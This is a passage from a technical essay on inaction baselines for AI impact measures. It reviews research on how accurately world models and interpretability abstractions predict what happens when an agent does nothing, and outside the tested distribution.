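A baseline one step away is close to the data only if the data show what happens when the agent does nothing. Gaggar, Berry and Murphey (2026), in *Does Your World Model Know Actions Have Consequences?*, retrained the part of a robot's world model that predicts the next state, using either successful demonstrations or demonstrations with random noise added to the actions. The two versions predicted states about equally well. But when Gaggar and colleagues perturbed an action and compared the predicted effect over five steps with the true effect, the version trained with noise was about 16% more accurate on a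 cube-pushing task and 48% more accurate on a peg-insertion task. These initial results from two simulated tasks suggest that low prediction error on ordinary behaviour doesn't show that a model can predict even a few steps of inaction, especially if the robot in the data never stops moving.

In a short comparison, both predictions also start from the same state, so any error they share cancels when one is subtracted from the other. *Look Back* (Kim, Abbasov et al., 2026) takes this further with models that edit an observed sequence of events instead of imagining a new one. Its example is a planet with three suns whose chaotic motion brings deadly heat at unexpected times. Predicting the weather there is very hard, but someone who has recorded how the suns moved can more easily work out whether taking shelter a day earlier would have helped.

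Kim and colleagues prove that such models can be easier to learn than ordinary world models when chance affects the next state much more than the agent's action does. One of their sufficient conditions requires a ratio of at least about 14 to 1 even at the first step. An hour without heating on a windy day might come close to that, but twenty hours would not, because by then the missing heat matters more than the weather. The record of a heated greenhouse also doesn't show what the keeper would have done in a cold one.

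Editing the observed past is also relevant to a disagreement about how baselines should handle chance events. Krakovna and colleagues imagine a room where, one time in ten, someone walks in and knocks over a vase. They want the agent not to interfere on those occasions and to keep the vase safe on all others, so the baseline should reflect whether the person comes in on that particular occasion. They add that it is unclear how to arrange this outside a simulation. Lindner and colleagues prefer to compare probabilities, as Armstrong and Levinstein do, because in a chaotic environment two individual histories will differ whatever the agent does. But an agent judged on probabilities could keep the visitor out and break the vase itself one time in ten, and the chance of a broken vase would be the same as without the agent. Kim and colleagues have not applied their models to impact measures, but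 the models might provide the baseline for a specific occasion.

### When inaction is a poor standard

A short comparison can be accurate and still useless. Lindner and colleagues object that inaction is unsafe in tasks that need continuous control. This applies especially to the stepwise baseline, which starts from the current state. A car that starts out parked stays parked under the inaction baseline, but under the stepwise baseline it is already moving when the driver stops driving. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving on a winding road. At any moment, doing nothing leads to a crash, so the agent gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, even if the model predicts the crash perfectly.

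Rollouts have a related flaw. To evaluate an action, they simulate the agent taking it and then doing nothing more. Lindner and colleagues point out that an agent that jumps could then not prepare its landing, so the penalty would treat an ordinary jump as a fall. They propose rollouts under a different policy, such as the agent's current one.

This change could also keep the rollouts closer to the data, although their reason for it has nothing to do with prediction. In the irrigation valve example, suppose the agent keeps heating the greenhouse in both rollouts. The temperature then stays between 15 and 25 °C for all 30 hours, and the abstraction has to predict only what happens when the water stops, which still requires data on dry plants but not on frozen ones.

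A designer could go further and use normal operation as the baseline, as Krakovna and colleagues suggest that a car's default might be to follow the road. They warn that such a default is hard to define for tasks in general. In the greenhouse it would mean heating as usual, which the data cover well, and it would give the correct scores of 100 for clearing the beds and 0 for heating. But these scores would measure departures from routine rather than the effect of having the agent there. If the heating leaks oil into a stream whenever it runs, the leak occurs in both the baseline and the outcome compared with it, so the agent is not penalized for it.

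## Experiments on abstraction accuracy outside the tested distribution

When an abstraction agrees with its network wherever researchers tested it, how well it agrees elsewhere affects how long an inaction baseline a designer can risk. If agreement usually holds, the greenhouse baseline could run for 20 idle hours, but if it tends to drop quickly, even six could be too many.

The ideal experiment would fit an abstraction to a world model using data from a working agent, then compare the two on a rollout in which the agent does nothing. Two searches of preprints from 2025 and 2026 found no such experiment, but neither covered journals or blogs, so one may exist.

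The closest studies each address only part of the question. Gaggar and colleagues compare a world model's predictions for altered actions with a simulator's results, using a readout that translates the model's internal states into quantities such as positions. They separate the model's error from the readout's error by applying the same readout to encodings of what actually happened. But the readout only translates states, so there is no causal model to test. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* uses an inaction baseline, but computes its penalty from estimated state values, without a causal abstraction. The evidence that follows is therefore indirect. Most of it comes from language models, and none of it involves an impact penalty.

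### Simplified networks that stop matching the original

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers, replaced one part of each with something simpler, and measured how often the original and simplified networks gave the same answer. The simplified networks have no named variables, so they are not abstractions in the sense used here. But researchers often study such simplifications to work out what a network computes, and the same question arises of whether they remain accurate on unfamiliar inputs.

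The main task was to close brackets. Each closing bracket has to match the most recent opening bracket that is still open. The sequences used 20 kinds of bracket, nested at most ten deep in training. The network appeared to have computed the nesting depth at each position, then found the latest open bracket at the right depth. It did the second step by comparing vectors of 32 numbers. Friedman and colleagues simplified this step by keeping only the few directions in which the vectors varied most across 1,000 training sequences.

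A simplified network that kept only four directions gave the same answer as the original almost 100% of the time on familiar patterns of opening and closing brackets. On new patterns, the original was still nearly perfect but the simplified network often answered differently, so anyone relying on it would have underestimated how well the original generalized. The same happened with deeper nesting, where the original got about 75% of answers right. A simplified network with eight directions did badly at depths 11 and 12, which the original could handle.

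Another simplification had the opposite fault. A transformer normally spreads its attention over several earlier symbols. The researchers forced all of it onto the highest-scoring one. The simplified model matched the original on new patterns but did slightly better at greater depths, so it would have made the network look more capable than it was.

The first kind of failure probably happens because the leading directions capture coarse features, such as whether the depth is odd or even, which are often enough for familiar sequences. Finer distinctions account for little of the variation in the training data, so the simplification drops them, even though the network needs them for harder cases. The same could happen with a world model that has learned about keepers from other greenhouses. If it represents the keeper in a direction that hardly varies between 15 and 25 °C, a simplification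 fitted to that range would probably leave the keeper out.

Friedman and colleagues think fitting the simplification to a wider range of data might close some of these gaps, but a feature that accounts for little variation can still matter a great deal for generalization.

Agreement fell more under some kinds of change than others. In a second experiment, slightly larger transformers learned to predict the next character in Java code. The simplified versions were less faithful on JavaScript, PHP and Go, but not clearly less faithful on Java code with deeper nesting. The largest effects came from simplifying a component that seems to copy words from earlier in the code. The original and simplified networks then agreed on 75% of repeated words in Java but on as few as 61% in other languages. In a third experiment, networks translated short instructions into commands. Agreement held up when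 a verb appeared in new combinations and fell slightly when the sequences became longer.

### Circuits on new versions of a task

Researchers later asked a similar question about circuits. A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that reproduces the network's behaviour on a task when researchers overwrite the rest.

In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) made several variants of each of four tasks by changing the wording, complexity or subject matter. They checked whether a circuit found on one variant performed about as well on another variant as that variant's own circuit did. Of the 136 pairs of variants they compared across three language models, the circuits transferred in both directions in 43 pairs, in only one direction in 86, and in neither direction in 7.

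Scores fell most in a task where the prompt lists which object is in which box and then asks about one of the boxes. Rai and colleagues score a circuit 1 if it fully restores the model's preference for the right answer and 0 if it does no better than a network with everything overwritten. A circuit found on questions about the first object scored 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth. The loss grew with the distance between positions. Circuits for neighbouring positions shared 60 to 76% of their combined connections, compared with 41% for the first and eighth positions. In a sequence-completion task, however, circuits transferred in both directions for all nine pairs.

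They also found that a circuit that scores well on varied data can combine two mechanisms. A circuit found on an equal mixture of arithmetic and box questions scored 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.70 on boxes, while one found on arithmetic alone scored −0.17 on boxes. This matters for the argument that a correctly identified mechanism carries over, because a description that fits varied data may combine several mechanisms that each work for only some inputs.

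Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, changed the inputs much less and got a more encouraging result. In their main task, models had to copy the next symbol from an earlier occurrence of the same sequence, and the inputs varied only in how common their symbols were in the training data. They extracted 75 circuits from five language models. Circuits for rare and common symbols had different connections, but each worked well on the other group's inputs. In every model except the smallest, the connections shared by most frequency groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

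*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* ran interchange interventions between inputs with rare and common symbols and found that the internal representations were interchangeable. To check that its methods could detect a real difference, it also tested them on small networks trained to use two different rules, and they found two mechanisms. These results are evidence that agreement under interchange interventions can survive a change of input, at least when the task and the structure of the input stay the same.

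The two studies are compatible, since a rare symbol is a new value for a familiar variable, while a question about the eighth object may require a partly different computation. A circuit's accuracy is also easy to overstate. Makou and colleagues got figures up to 85 percentage points higher when they kept every outgoing connection of the selected components instead of only the connections found in the search.

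Different circuits can also reflect the same computation. According to *Certified Circuits* (2026), a core limitation of the field is that swapping examples for equivalent ones can change the circuit substantially. Makou and colleagues' results suggest that some of these changes occur because the search method has to choose among connections that can perform the same function.

### Checking whether a known mechanism is active

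An abstraction that sometimes fails would be less of a problem if we could tell when it fails. In a closely related test, Huang and colleagues used causal variables that earlier work had identified in language models to predict whether a model would answer an unfamiliar input correctly. Most of the experiments used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which has 8 billion parameters.

| Task | Changes to the input, with the model's accuracy before and after |
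|---|---|
| Give the name that occurs only once | Chinese names: 98% to 83%; new wording: 98% to 71% |
| Say whether a price lies in a range | different currency: 96% to 91%; typing errors: 96% to 80% |
| Name the country a city is in | another language: 90% to 86%; unusual examples: 90% to 78% |
| Answer multiple-choice questions | new option labels: 65% to 60%; a misleading extra option: 65% to 55% |
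| Pretend not to know Harry Potter | longer passages: 97% to 96%; new wording: 97% to 92% |

The better method, counterfactual simulation, uses interchange interventions. In the first task, the abstraction has a variable for whether the right name came first or second. For example, an unfamiliar input might mention Li Bai and Du Fu, then Du Fu again, and the model might answer "Li Bai", the first name.

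1. Run the model on the unfamiliar input and record the internal value of the position variable.
2. Choose a familiar input that the model answers correctly, say one about Anna and Tom, and run the model on it with the recorded value swapped in.
3. Check whether the model now gives the first name, Anna, as the abstraction predicts.
4. Repeat this with other familiar inputs. The share of swaps that succeed is the score for the original answer.

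If the score is high, the model has probably computed the variable in the usual way, so its answer is probably right. The other method, value probing, takes less compute. It trains a linear classifier to predict the variable's value ("first" or "second") on familiar inputs, then uses the classifier's confidence on the new input as the score. Low confidence means the internal state lies between the known values or outside their range.

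Huang and colleagues rated each method by its AUC-ROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. On unfamiliar inputs, counterfactual simulation improved the average AUC-ROC by 13.84% over earlier methods and did best on eight of the ten changes. With Chinese names it reached 0.997, compared with 0.767 for the model's confidence in its answer. With a different currency, the figures were 0.856 and 0.631. The advantage was small for multiple-choice questions, where the abstraction covers the choice of an option but not the knowledge needed to choose well. Value probing was usually weaker, reaching 0.611 with Chinese names.

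One series of tests varied the distance. Each prompt gave two example cities in the same country and then asked about a city elsewhere. The model did much worse on some countries than others.

| Country in the examples | Model's accuracy | AUC-ROC, model's confidence | AUC-ROC, counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnam | 89% | 0.933 | 0.932 |
| Zimbabwe | 82% | 0.898 | 0.947 |
| Panama | 78% | 0.792 | 0.934 |
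| Suriname | 72% | 0.739 | 0.931 |

The model's confidence became a worse guide as its accuracy fell, but counterfactual simulation stayed equally reliable.

The mechanism broke down in some cases and not in others. The model answered 98% of the ordinary name questions correctly and 83% of those with Chinese names. An AUC-ROC of 0.997 suggests that in most of the wrong answers, the position variable no longer had its usual effect when moved to a familiar input. The method worked because of this difference between cases. An abstraction that assumed the mechanism was still active would have been wrong about many of them.

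On familiar inputs, variables with higher IIA generally predicted correctness better, but this relationship disappeared once IIA came close to 1. Some variables in early layers had a strong causal effect but predicted correctness badly, probably because the model computes them whether or not its final answer is correct.

Counterfactual simulation is appealing for an inaction baseline because it doesn't require knowing the right answer. A designer could take the internal value of the temperature from hour 12 of an idle rollout, insert it into familiar runs, and check that it still has the expected effect. But all ten changes were designed to leave the correct method for solving the task unchanged. The keeper's heater changes the correct prediction itself, so a network that had never encountered a keeper could pass the check and still make wrong predictions about the plants.

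### An edit inside a world model

In the experiment closest to the problem, Liu and Chen edited a world model's 192 internal numbers once, to change the velocity of one of two colliding discs, then let the model run unaided for 12 steps. Because their simulator is deterministic, they could compare every altered rollout with the course the discs would really have taken.

In the main version, the network trained half on ordinary trajectories and half on counterfactual ones, in which one disc's horizontal or vertical velocity suddenly changes. To find a compact edit, Liu and Chen took 1,024 such changes, recorded the difference each one made to the network's internal state, and computed the directions that captured most of these differences. They then used a linear formula to predict how far to move the state along each direction, given the discs' positions and velocities and the desired change.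 In tests, they made the edit at step 7.

A rollout passed if it stayed within limits on five measures, covering the altered velocity, quantities derived from it, everything that should not have changed, the later course, and consistency with the simulator's physics. A network passed if at least 80% of its rollouts passed in both collision and collision-free cases, and if control edits failed as they should. One or two directions were not enough, and four were the fewest that worked. The researchers then froze the procedure and repeated it on three newly trained networks.

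| New network | Rollouts passed, no collision | Rollouts passed, collision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.7% | 91.4% |
| 2 | 100% | 92.2% |
| 3 | 71.1% | 97.3% |

Two of the three new networks passed, which met the preregistered standard. The third failed in the cases without collisions, where the limit on errors in the later course was just over half the limit for collisions. When Liu and Chen showed the networks the altered disc directly instead of editing their internal states, at least 92.2% of rollouts passed in every condition. So the third network could predict the altered course, and its failure came from the edit. Random edits of the same size never met the target, and edits aimed at the wrong disc or the wrong time also behaved as the controls required.

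#### The failed test with positions

They then tried to change a disc's position by 0.05, 0.10 or 0.20, in a box where its centre can move over a range of 9.5. All three networks passed the basic rollout test for every size of change. But they also passed with a random edit and with no edit, so passing was not evidence that the intended edit worked. All three networks failed the check that the edit affected the right disc.

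The size of the changes helps to explain this. Liu and Chen measure the error in the later course by dividing the error in each coordinate by a typical spread and taking the root mean square over both discs, all coordinates and all 12 steps. If a disc's position should shift by 0.20 and the network does not respond, the error in a run without collisions is between 0.10 and 0.13, well within the limit of 0.287 used in the velocity experiment. If the network does not respond to the largest velocity change, 0.264, the error is 0.34 to 0.40, above the limit, because the disc drifts further off course at every step. For the smallest velocity change, 0.066, the error is only about 0.09, so the success with velocities depends mainly on the larger edits.

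An impact measure could have the same weakness. If idle and tended greenhouses differ little during the test period, an abstraction that ignores the difference can still score well.

#### The effect of training on more counterfactuals

Liu and Chen also trained networks on three mixtures of data, keeping the total amount of training the same. They tested every network on joint changes, which alter both velocity components of one disc at once. Here they gave the networks the altered disc as input and did not edit their internal states. The figures are medians over three networks.

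| Training data | Rollouts passed | Error at the last step |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary trajectories only | 88.1% | 0.179 |
| Half ordinary, half single changes | 95.7% | 0.130 |
| Half ordinary, a quarter single changes, a quarter joint changes | 96.1% | 0.050 |

Even the networks trained only on ordinary trajectories usually passed, which is mildly encouraging for world models trained on ordinary data. But their error at the last step was more than three times that of the networks trained on joint changes. In the latter, the internal effect of a joint change was also closer to the sum of the effects of the two single changes, with the mismatch falling from 0.858 to 0.495, where 0 is a perfect match. There were only three networks per mixture, and some individual networks were exceptions, so Liu and Chen describe this only as an association.

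The internal edit also carried over to joint changes, although its directions and formula were fitted only to single changes. In networks trained without joint changes, 90.1% of rollouts passed, with an error of 0.157 at the last step. This result extends modestly beyond the fitted examples, since the combined change was no larger than the single changes already covered and the resulting speeds were within the familiar range.

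#### Why the claim has limits

Liu and Chen state where their result applies as a product of three sets:

Ω = Ω_state × Ω_int × Ω_time

These are the states, edits and times they tested, so Ω is close to a tested region. The experiments give a reason for each limit. An edit that worked for velocity did not show the same success for position, so success with one kind of edit doesn't establish that another kind will work. The directions differed between networks, so each network needed its own fit. An edit fitted at step 7 also worked at steps 5, 6, 8 and 9 in two of the three networks, but they did not test it at step 50.

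The experiments also had no agent, and the network's action input was always zero. In a sense, every rollout was therefore a rollout of inaction. But the training data also contained only inaction, so the experiments didn't test whether the network could generalize from a world in which an agent acts to one in which it stops.

### How far each study went from the data

| Study | What changed | How far | Result |
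|---|---|---|---|
| Friedman and colleagues | Bracket patterns, nesting depth, programming language | From a depth of 10 in training to as much as 20 | Agreement with the original network fell in most tests but not all |
| Huang and colleagues | Names, wording, symbols, examples | Far enough to lower the model's accuracy by 1 to 27 percentage points | Known variables predicted which answers were wrong |
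| Liu and Chen | Velocity of a disc | Within the range used to fit the edit, apart from new combinations | The edited rollout followed the true course in two of three new networks |

Only Friedman and colleagues measured how often a simpler description and the full network agree on unfamiliar inputs, which is what a designer most needs to know. Their results are evidence against assuming agreement, even when the inputs change in ways that would look minor to a person who understands brackets. However, their simplifications kept the directions that varied most, without checking what those directions caused. An abstraction found through interchange interventions might do better, as the copying experiments suggest, or it might drop the same rarely used features.

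It is hard to compare how far these experiments moved from the tested distribution with how far an idle greenhouse would move. Doubling the nesting depth may be a smaller change than letting the greenhouse cool to 0 °C, because brackets follow the same rule at every depth. The 12-step rollouts with the discs stayed among familiar states, while the bracket and language tests used unfamiliar inputs but no long rollout of a physical environment. An inaction baseline can involve both, and none of these experiments measured how an abstraction's error grows when a long rollout reaches unfamiliar states.

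## Whether the learned world model is right when the agent does nothing

An abstraction that matches its network through all 20 idle hours in the greenhouse still reproduces any error in the network's world model. For example, a network that has never encountered a keeper might wrongly predict 100 dead plants, and the abstraction would then make the same prediction.

### Why inaction is hard to learn

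One problem is a shortage of long idle periods in the training data. Suppose engineers collect data by switching the heating off at random for half of all hours. A run of ten idle hours then starts at any given hour with probability 0.5¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024, which gives eight or nine starts a year. A run of 20 idle hours would start about once in 120 years. A network that predicts one hour at a time doesn't need whole runs in its training data, but it does need examples of the states along the way. Unless the heater breaks down, the greenhouse reaches 10 °C only after a long idle period.

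The idle hours in the data can also mislead. Suppose an unheated greenhouse keeps its temperature in a sunny hour and loses 2 °C in a dull one, and half of all hours are sunny. The agent has a light sensor, and turns the heating off in 90% of sunny hours but only 10% of dull ones. If the training data leave out the sensor's readings, the average loss in idle hours is

0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 °C

If someone forces the agent to stay idle, half of the idle hours are dull and the average loss is 1 °C per hour. Starting from 20 °C, the network would predict about 16 °C after 20 idle hours, while the real temperature would average 0 °C without a keeper. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (Kim, 2026) states the general point, which is standard in causal inference, that a model that predicts observed transitions well may still be wrong about other actions unless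 the training includes interventions or someone adds causal assumptions. Switching the heating off at random removes this bias, but long idle runs would still be scarce in the data.

People also adapt to an agent. Someone who has lived with the tidying robot for a year may have stopped checking the windows, so the floor could get wetter on the first idle day than on any day before the robot arrived. After a week of wet floors, the resident would probably start checking again. Predictions based on records from before the robot would therefore be wrong about the first idle day, and predictions based on data collected while it was working would be wrong about the tenth. A network could predict both days correctly only if its state included what the resident has noticed.

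### Accurate predictions from a wrong model

Good scores on ordinary predictions don't rule out errors like these. In an extreme example from *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024), two players drop discs into seven columns that each hold 1,000 discs, until the board is full. A program that picks a column at random keeps no record of the board, yet its move is legal in more than 99% of states because a column is rarely full.

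In their main experiment, Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on directions for taxi rides in Manhattan, using a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each network received a start and a destination and produced the turns one by one. One network learned from shortest routes, one from shortest routes on maps with randomly altered street lengths, and one from random walks. Nearly 100% of the networks' predicted next turns were legal. The researchers then forced detours by sometimes replacing a network's turn with a random legal one, and counted how many of the resulting routes were valid.

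| Training routes | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% of turns | 50% of turns | 75% of turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Shortest, with altered street lengths | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

Shortest routes resemble data from a competent agent, which seldom gets into the situations it is there to prevent. Even rare departures from that routine caused many failures, while training on aimless routes prevented most of them. (The comparison with world models is loose, since these networks choose turns and don't predict the result of a given action.)

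Even for the random-walk network, the map that Vafa and colleagues reconstructed from its routes had streets with impossible directions, and they concluded that it was very far from the real one. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas looked inside the same network and disagreed in *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026). They inserted the network's internal code for an intersection, gave the network a move, and checked which intersection's code grew most. The correct next intersection ranked first for 76.6% of the streets they tested and in the top five for 93.3%.

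Beckmann and colleagues traced the failures to the network losing track of the taxi's position. This happened most in rides that had lasted at least 60 moves and were at least 20 moves from the destination. Such states made up 0.1% of the training distribution but 5.4% of the test that had produced the strange map. When they strengthened the internal signal for the correct position, the probability of illegal moves fell substantially.

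The network also had similar representations for intersections with the same legal moves, so it could confuse two of them without making an illegal move. A world model could likewise confuse a greenhouse that has a keeper with one that doesn't, since the two behave alike until they reach 10 °C.

This reanalysis complicates the case against extrapolation. An abstraction consisting of the correct street map would not match the network on the long rides, but it would describe Manhattan correctly because the abstraction error and the world-model error would cancel. A simple mechanism can therefore be more reliable than the network it came from, although Beckmann and colleagues could confirm that this one was correct only because they had a map of Manhattan.

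In the second study in this line, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a 109-million-parameter transformer on planetary orbits from 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions of the planets' positions in new systems had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet, and searched for the formula that best fitted its predictions. Newton's law makes the force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. From five samples of solar systems they got five different formulas, all wrong, and three of them depended only on one mass. The same search found Newton's law every time they ran it on a model given the true masses, positions and velocities.

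Force was a new output for the network, so this failure shows that its internal states didn't make force easy to learn. It doesn't directly show that the network would mispredict a disturbed orbit. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) help to explain why it might. They attribute part of the failure to the original set-up, which divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave the bins unrelated starting codes. They used continuous coordinates instead and added noise to the training inputs. Their transformers then fitted an ellipse to the orbit and continued it when given a long window of past positions, but developed internal representations of Newton's forces when the window was restricted to the immediate past.

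Both methods work on an undisturbed orbit, but they should give different results after an intervention. Suppose a planet circles a sun at distance 1, in units where its speed is also 1. If something halves its speed, gravity pulls it to within 0.14 of the sun, but a network that kept predicting the original circle would leave it at distance 1. Stopping an agent that has been holding a greenhouse at 20 °C is the same kind of disturbance, because a network could have learned that the temperature stays at 20 °C without learning what keeps it there.

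### What broad competence guarantees

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, prove that an agent must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment if it does well enough under a large enough range of changes to that environment. The changes are interventions on the environment's variables, such as fixing one at a constant or shifting its values, and random mixtures of these interventions. The agent is told which change has occurred and chooses a policy for it. If those policies are always optimal, they are enough to reconstruct the causal graph and its probabilities in almost all environments. If they are slightly worse than optimal, the reconstruction is approximate.

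The theorem assumes that the best policy depends on the environment. It also assumes that the agent's decision affects its reward but none of the other variables that the reward depends on. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella is in this position, because the umbrella doesn't affect the rain.

That second assumption excludes most of the cases an impact measure is meant for. Where it holds, the relevant part of the world is the same whether the agent acts or not, so the inaction baseline is what the agent observes. Heating a greenhouse violates it, since heating changes the temperature and the temperature determines whether the plants live. The changes also don't include the agent's own absence, because they all affect the environment. The nearest equivalent would be a heater that fails for 20 hours. An agent that had shown it could handle such failures would probably have learned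 about the keeper, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

In a follow-up on general agents, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) allow the agent's actions to change the environment. They assume a finite number of states, all visible to the agent, with fixed rules and a way to get from any state to any other. If an agent achieves every goal up to a certain length about as reliably as possible, we can estimate from its choices how likely each next state is after each action. For example, to estimate how often a greenhouse at 11 °C cools to 10 °C in an idle hour, we let the agent choose between making this happen at most r times in n attempts and making it happen more than r times. The value of r at which its choice switches gives the estimate, and the possible error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n.

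If doing nothing is one of the actions, this result covers inaction, one step at a time. But a working greenhouse agent doesn't meet the theorem's conditions. Nobody has tested whether the agent can achieve goals at 10 °C. The agent also can't get from dead plants back to live ones, so the theorem excludes the irreversible damage that impact measures are supposed to prevent. Small errors also accumulate. If each step has a 1% chance of going wrong, a 20-step rollout has an 18% chance of including at least one error. People may also treat an agent differently when it is choosing to wait than when they know it is switched off.

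The taxi results fit this pattern. Beckmann and colleagues found a largely accurate map in the network that coped best with detours. To rely on the theorems for an inaction baseline, designers would have to show that the agent is competent in the cold greenhouse, which requires the same experience that is missing from the training data.

### Training world models on counterfactuals

In *CausalVAE as a Plug-in for World Models*, Ding, Lai and colleagues (2026) try to improve world models directly by adding a layer that arranges a model's internal variables in a learned causal graph. To test the layer, they change something in a recorded state, such as an object's position, and simulate what happens next. The score is the percentage of queries in which the world model ranks this simulated future first among a set of candidates. In a simulation of three bodies under gravity, the layer raised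 one model's score from 11.0% to 41.0%.

The true future still failed to rank first in 59% of queries. When it didn't rank first, it usually came second, judging by the average of 1/rank, which was close to the highest value possible with 41% first places. A ranking also doesn't measure the size of an error, and an impact penalty depends on size. On ordinary futures ten steps ahead, the same model ranked the true one first in only 5% of queries with the layer and 7% without it. Results also varied between models, and in a chemistry simulation another model's counterfactual score fell from 52.6 to 35.9. Ding and colleagues intervened on the state but never on the agent's action, so their test includes no comparison with inaction.

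Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Learning Counterfactual World Models for Embodied Reasoning under Partial Observability*, do vary the actions. They train a model to represent two predicted futures differently if they lead to different outcomes, even when the camera images look alike. For example, pushing an object behind a screen may change nothing visible for several steps. They score a model by how often it places a pair of futures with different outcomes further apart in its internal space than a pair with the same outcome. On a pushing task with hidden objects, their model scored 0.84, compared with 0.71 for the best earlier method, and the robot succeeded in 74.6% of attempts instead of 65.1%.

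This addresses a danger for impact measures, because if a model merges the futures with and without an action, the measured impact will be zero. But a model can distinguish the two futures and still predict both incorrectly. The alternative actions in training come from random sampling, from policies and planners, or from stored experience. None of these is likely to supply 20 consecutive idle hours, so designers would have to add such sequences deliberately, along with their true outcomes.

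### A typical idle future and this one

An ordinary rollout samples new chance events, so it gives a typical future in which the agent does nothing. To find out what the agent changed on a particular day, we need to simulate inaction with that day's chance events.

Suppose hail kills 40 of the 100 plants on half of all days, whatever the agent does. One of the agent's actions is harmless, and another kills ten more plants. The table gives the average deviation, measured as the absolute difference in the number of live plants.

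| What we compare | Harmless action | Action that kills ten plants |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome and baseline with the same hail | 0 | 10 |
| Outcome and baseline with hail drawn separately | 20 | 25 |
| Actual outcome with the average baseline | 20 | 20 |
| Average outcome with the average baseline | 0 | 10 |

When the hail differs between the two sides, the penalty charges the agent for the weather and partly or wholly hides the harm it did. Squared deviations show where the extra amount comes from. If A is the number of live plants after the action and B the number in the baseline,

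E[(A − B)²] = (E[A] − E[B])² + Var(A) + Var(B) − 2·Cov(A, B)

The variance and covariance terms cancel when the same hail falls whether the agent acts or does nothing. If the hail is drawn separately for each case, the covariance is zero and the two variances add 800 to the penalty for either action. Comparing averages avoids this added penalty, but it also fails to penalize an agent that keeps a clumsy visitor out and then breaks the vase itself as often as the visitor would have.

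To hold chance events fixed, Kim and colleagues take a recorded step, find the random numbers with which their world model would reproduce it, and run the model again with the same numbers and a different action. They tested this on a game in which a dinosaur has to stand, jump or duck as obstacles appear at random. When a new obstacle had entered the picture, the average pixel error was 2.34 with the recovered numbers and 9.57 with fresh ones, on a scale from 0 to 255. The method therefore mostly kept the obstacle that had appeared in the recorded step.

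Standing is the closest thing to inaction in this game, and some of the alternatives they tested must have been "stand". But they report no separate results for standing and no long sequences of it. When they ran the model for eight decisions in a row, 9.9% of the frames had a missing or invented obstacle. Doubling the computation for each frame cut this to 3.9%. An impact measure would count each missing or invented obstacle as something the agent had caused or prevented.

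Their guarantee for learned models also requires every situation along the alternative branch to be at most κ times as likely there as in training. The bound on the error grows with the square root of κ. If the idle branch enters states that never occurred in training, κ is infinite and the bound places no limit on the error.

Even a model that gets every probability right may not determine what would have happened on a particular occasion if the agent had done nothing. Suppose each of 100 plants has an even chance of surviving the winter, whether or not the agent waters it. In one causal model, watering makes no difference to any plant. In another, it saves every plant that would have died and kills every plant that would have lived. Both models give the same probabilities, and no experiment can tell them apart, because nobody can observe the same plant both watered and unwatered through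 the same winter. If the agent waters all the plants and the deviation counts those whose fate it changed, the deviation is 0 under the first model and 100 under the second.

Kim and colleagues acknowledge this ambiguity, but it does little harm to their method, which uses counterfactuals to train policies. They prove that every causal model with the right probabilities gives the correct training signal on average. An impact penalty based on individual outcomes has no such guarantee. A designer can resolve part of the ambiguity by recording chance events and reusing them in the baseline. This works for hail, which a weather station could record, because it falls whether or not the agent is running, but the keeper's visits may depend on what the agent does.

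## Testing an abstraction on the baseline itself

If nobody has tested an abstraction at the inaction baseline, engineers can test it there without touching the greenhouse. They set the heating to "off" in the network's input for 20 predicted hours, run the abstraction over the same 20 hours, and compare its predictions with the network's at every step. Méloux and colleagues describe AI systems as fully observable and perfectly manipulable, which is rare among the things scientists study. Measuring abstraction error at the baseline therefore takes only computing time.

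World-model error is harder to measure because the measurement requires a real greenhouse that has gone unheated for 20 hours. An idle rollout in the network can show that an abstraction leaves out a keeper only if the network represents that keeper.

A designer who can run the network at the baseline could also drop the abstraction's cooling rule and take the baseline from the network's rollout. The abstraction would then only translate the network's final state into a number of live plants. That translation needs testing too, because engineers fitted it to states between 15 and 25 °C, and Chen and Liu's experiments with colliding discs suggest that a network may store the same information differently a few steps later. If the network also predicts sensor readings, engineers can compare the translated temperature at hour 12 with the thermometer reading the network predicts for that hour.

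Idle rollouts also help with swaps. Grant and colleagues' proposed remedy for misleading swaps requires natural internal states with the right values. The data contain none for a greenhouse at 8 °C, but the network produces them whenever it runs through an idle rollout. Engineers could take its internal code for the temperature at hour 12, insert it at hour 3, and check that the predictions continue from 8 °C.

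### Errors that a test can miss

A test at the baseline helps only if it can detect an error in the abstraction. Méloux and colleagues built a benchmark of ten simulated systems, including a gas, a population of predators and prey, a gene network, a small transformer and an early microprocessor. For each system, they wrote a correct abstraction and one or more incorrect ones, then tried more than thirty measures of agreement. On a scale from 0 to 1, they wanted a measure to give correct abstractions an error of at most 0.10 and incorrect ones at least 0.15. Only interventional measures reliably distinguished the two.

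The table lists the mistakes in their six controlled cases, which are hard or impossible to find by observation alone.

| What is wrong with the abstraction | Detected by IIA |
|---|---|
| It omits a resource that affects the final number of prey | no |
| It omits two variables that can switch the output on by another route | no |
| It has the wrong formula for an intermediate variable, and a later formula compensates | no |
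| It says that an intermediate variable affects the output, but it doesn't | yes |
| It is wrong about a value that no input produces | yes |
| It says that an intermediate variable has no effect on the output, but it does | no |

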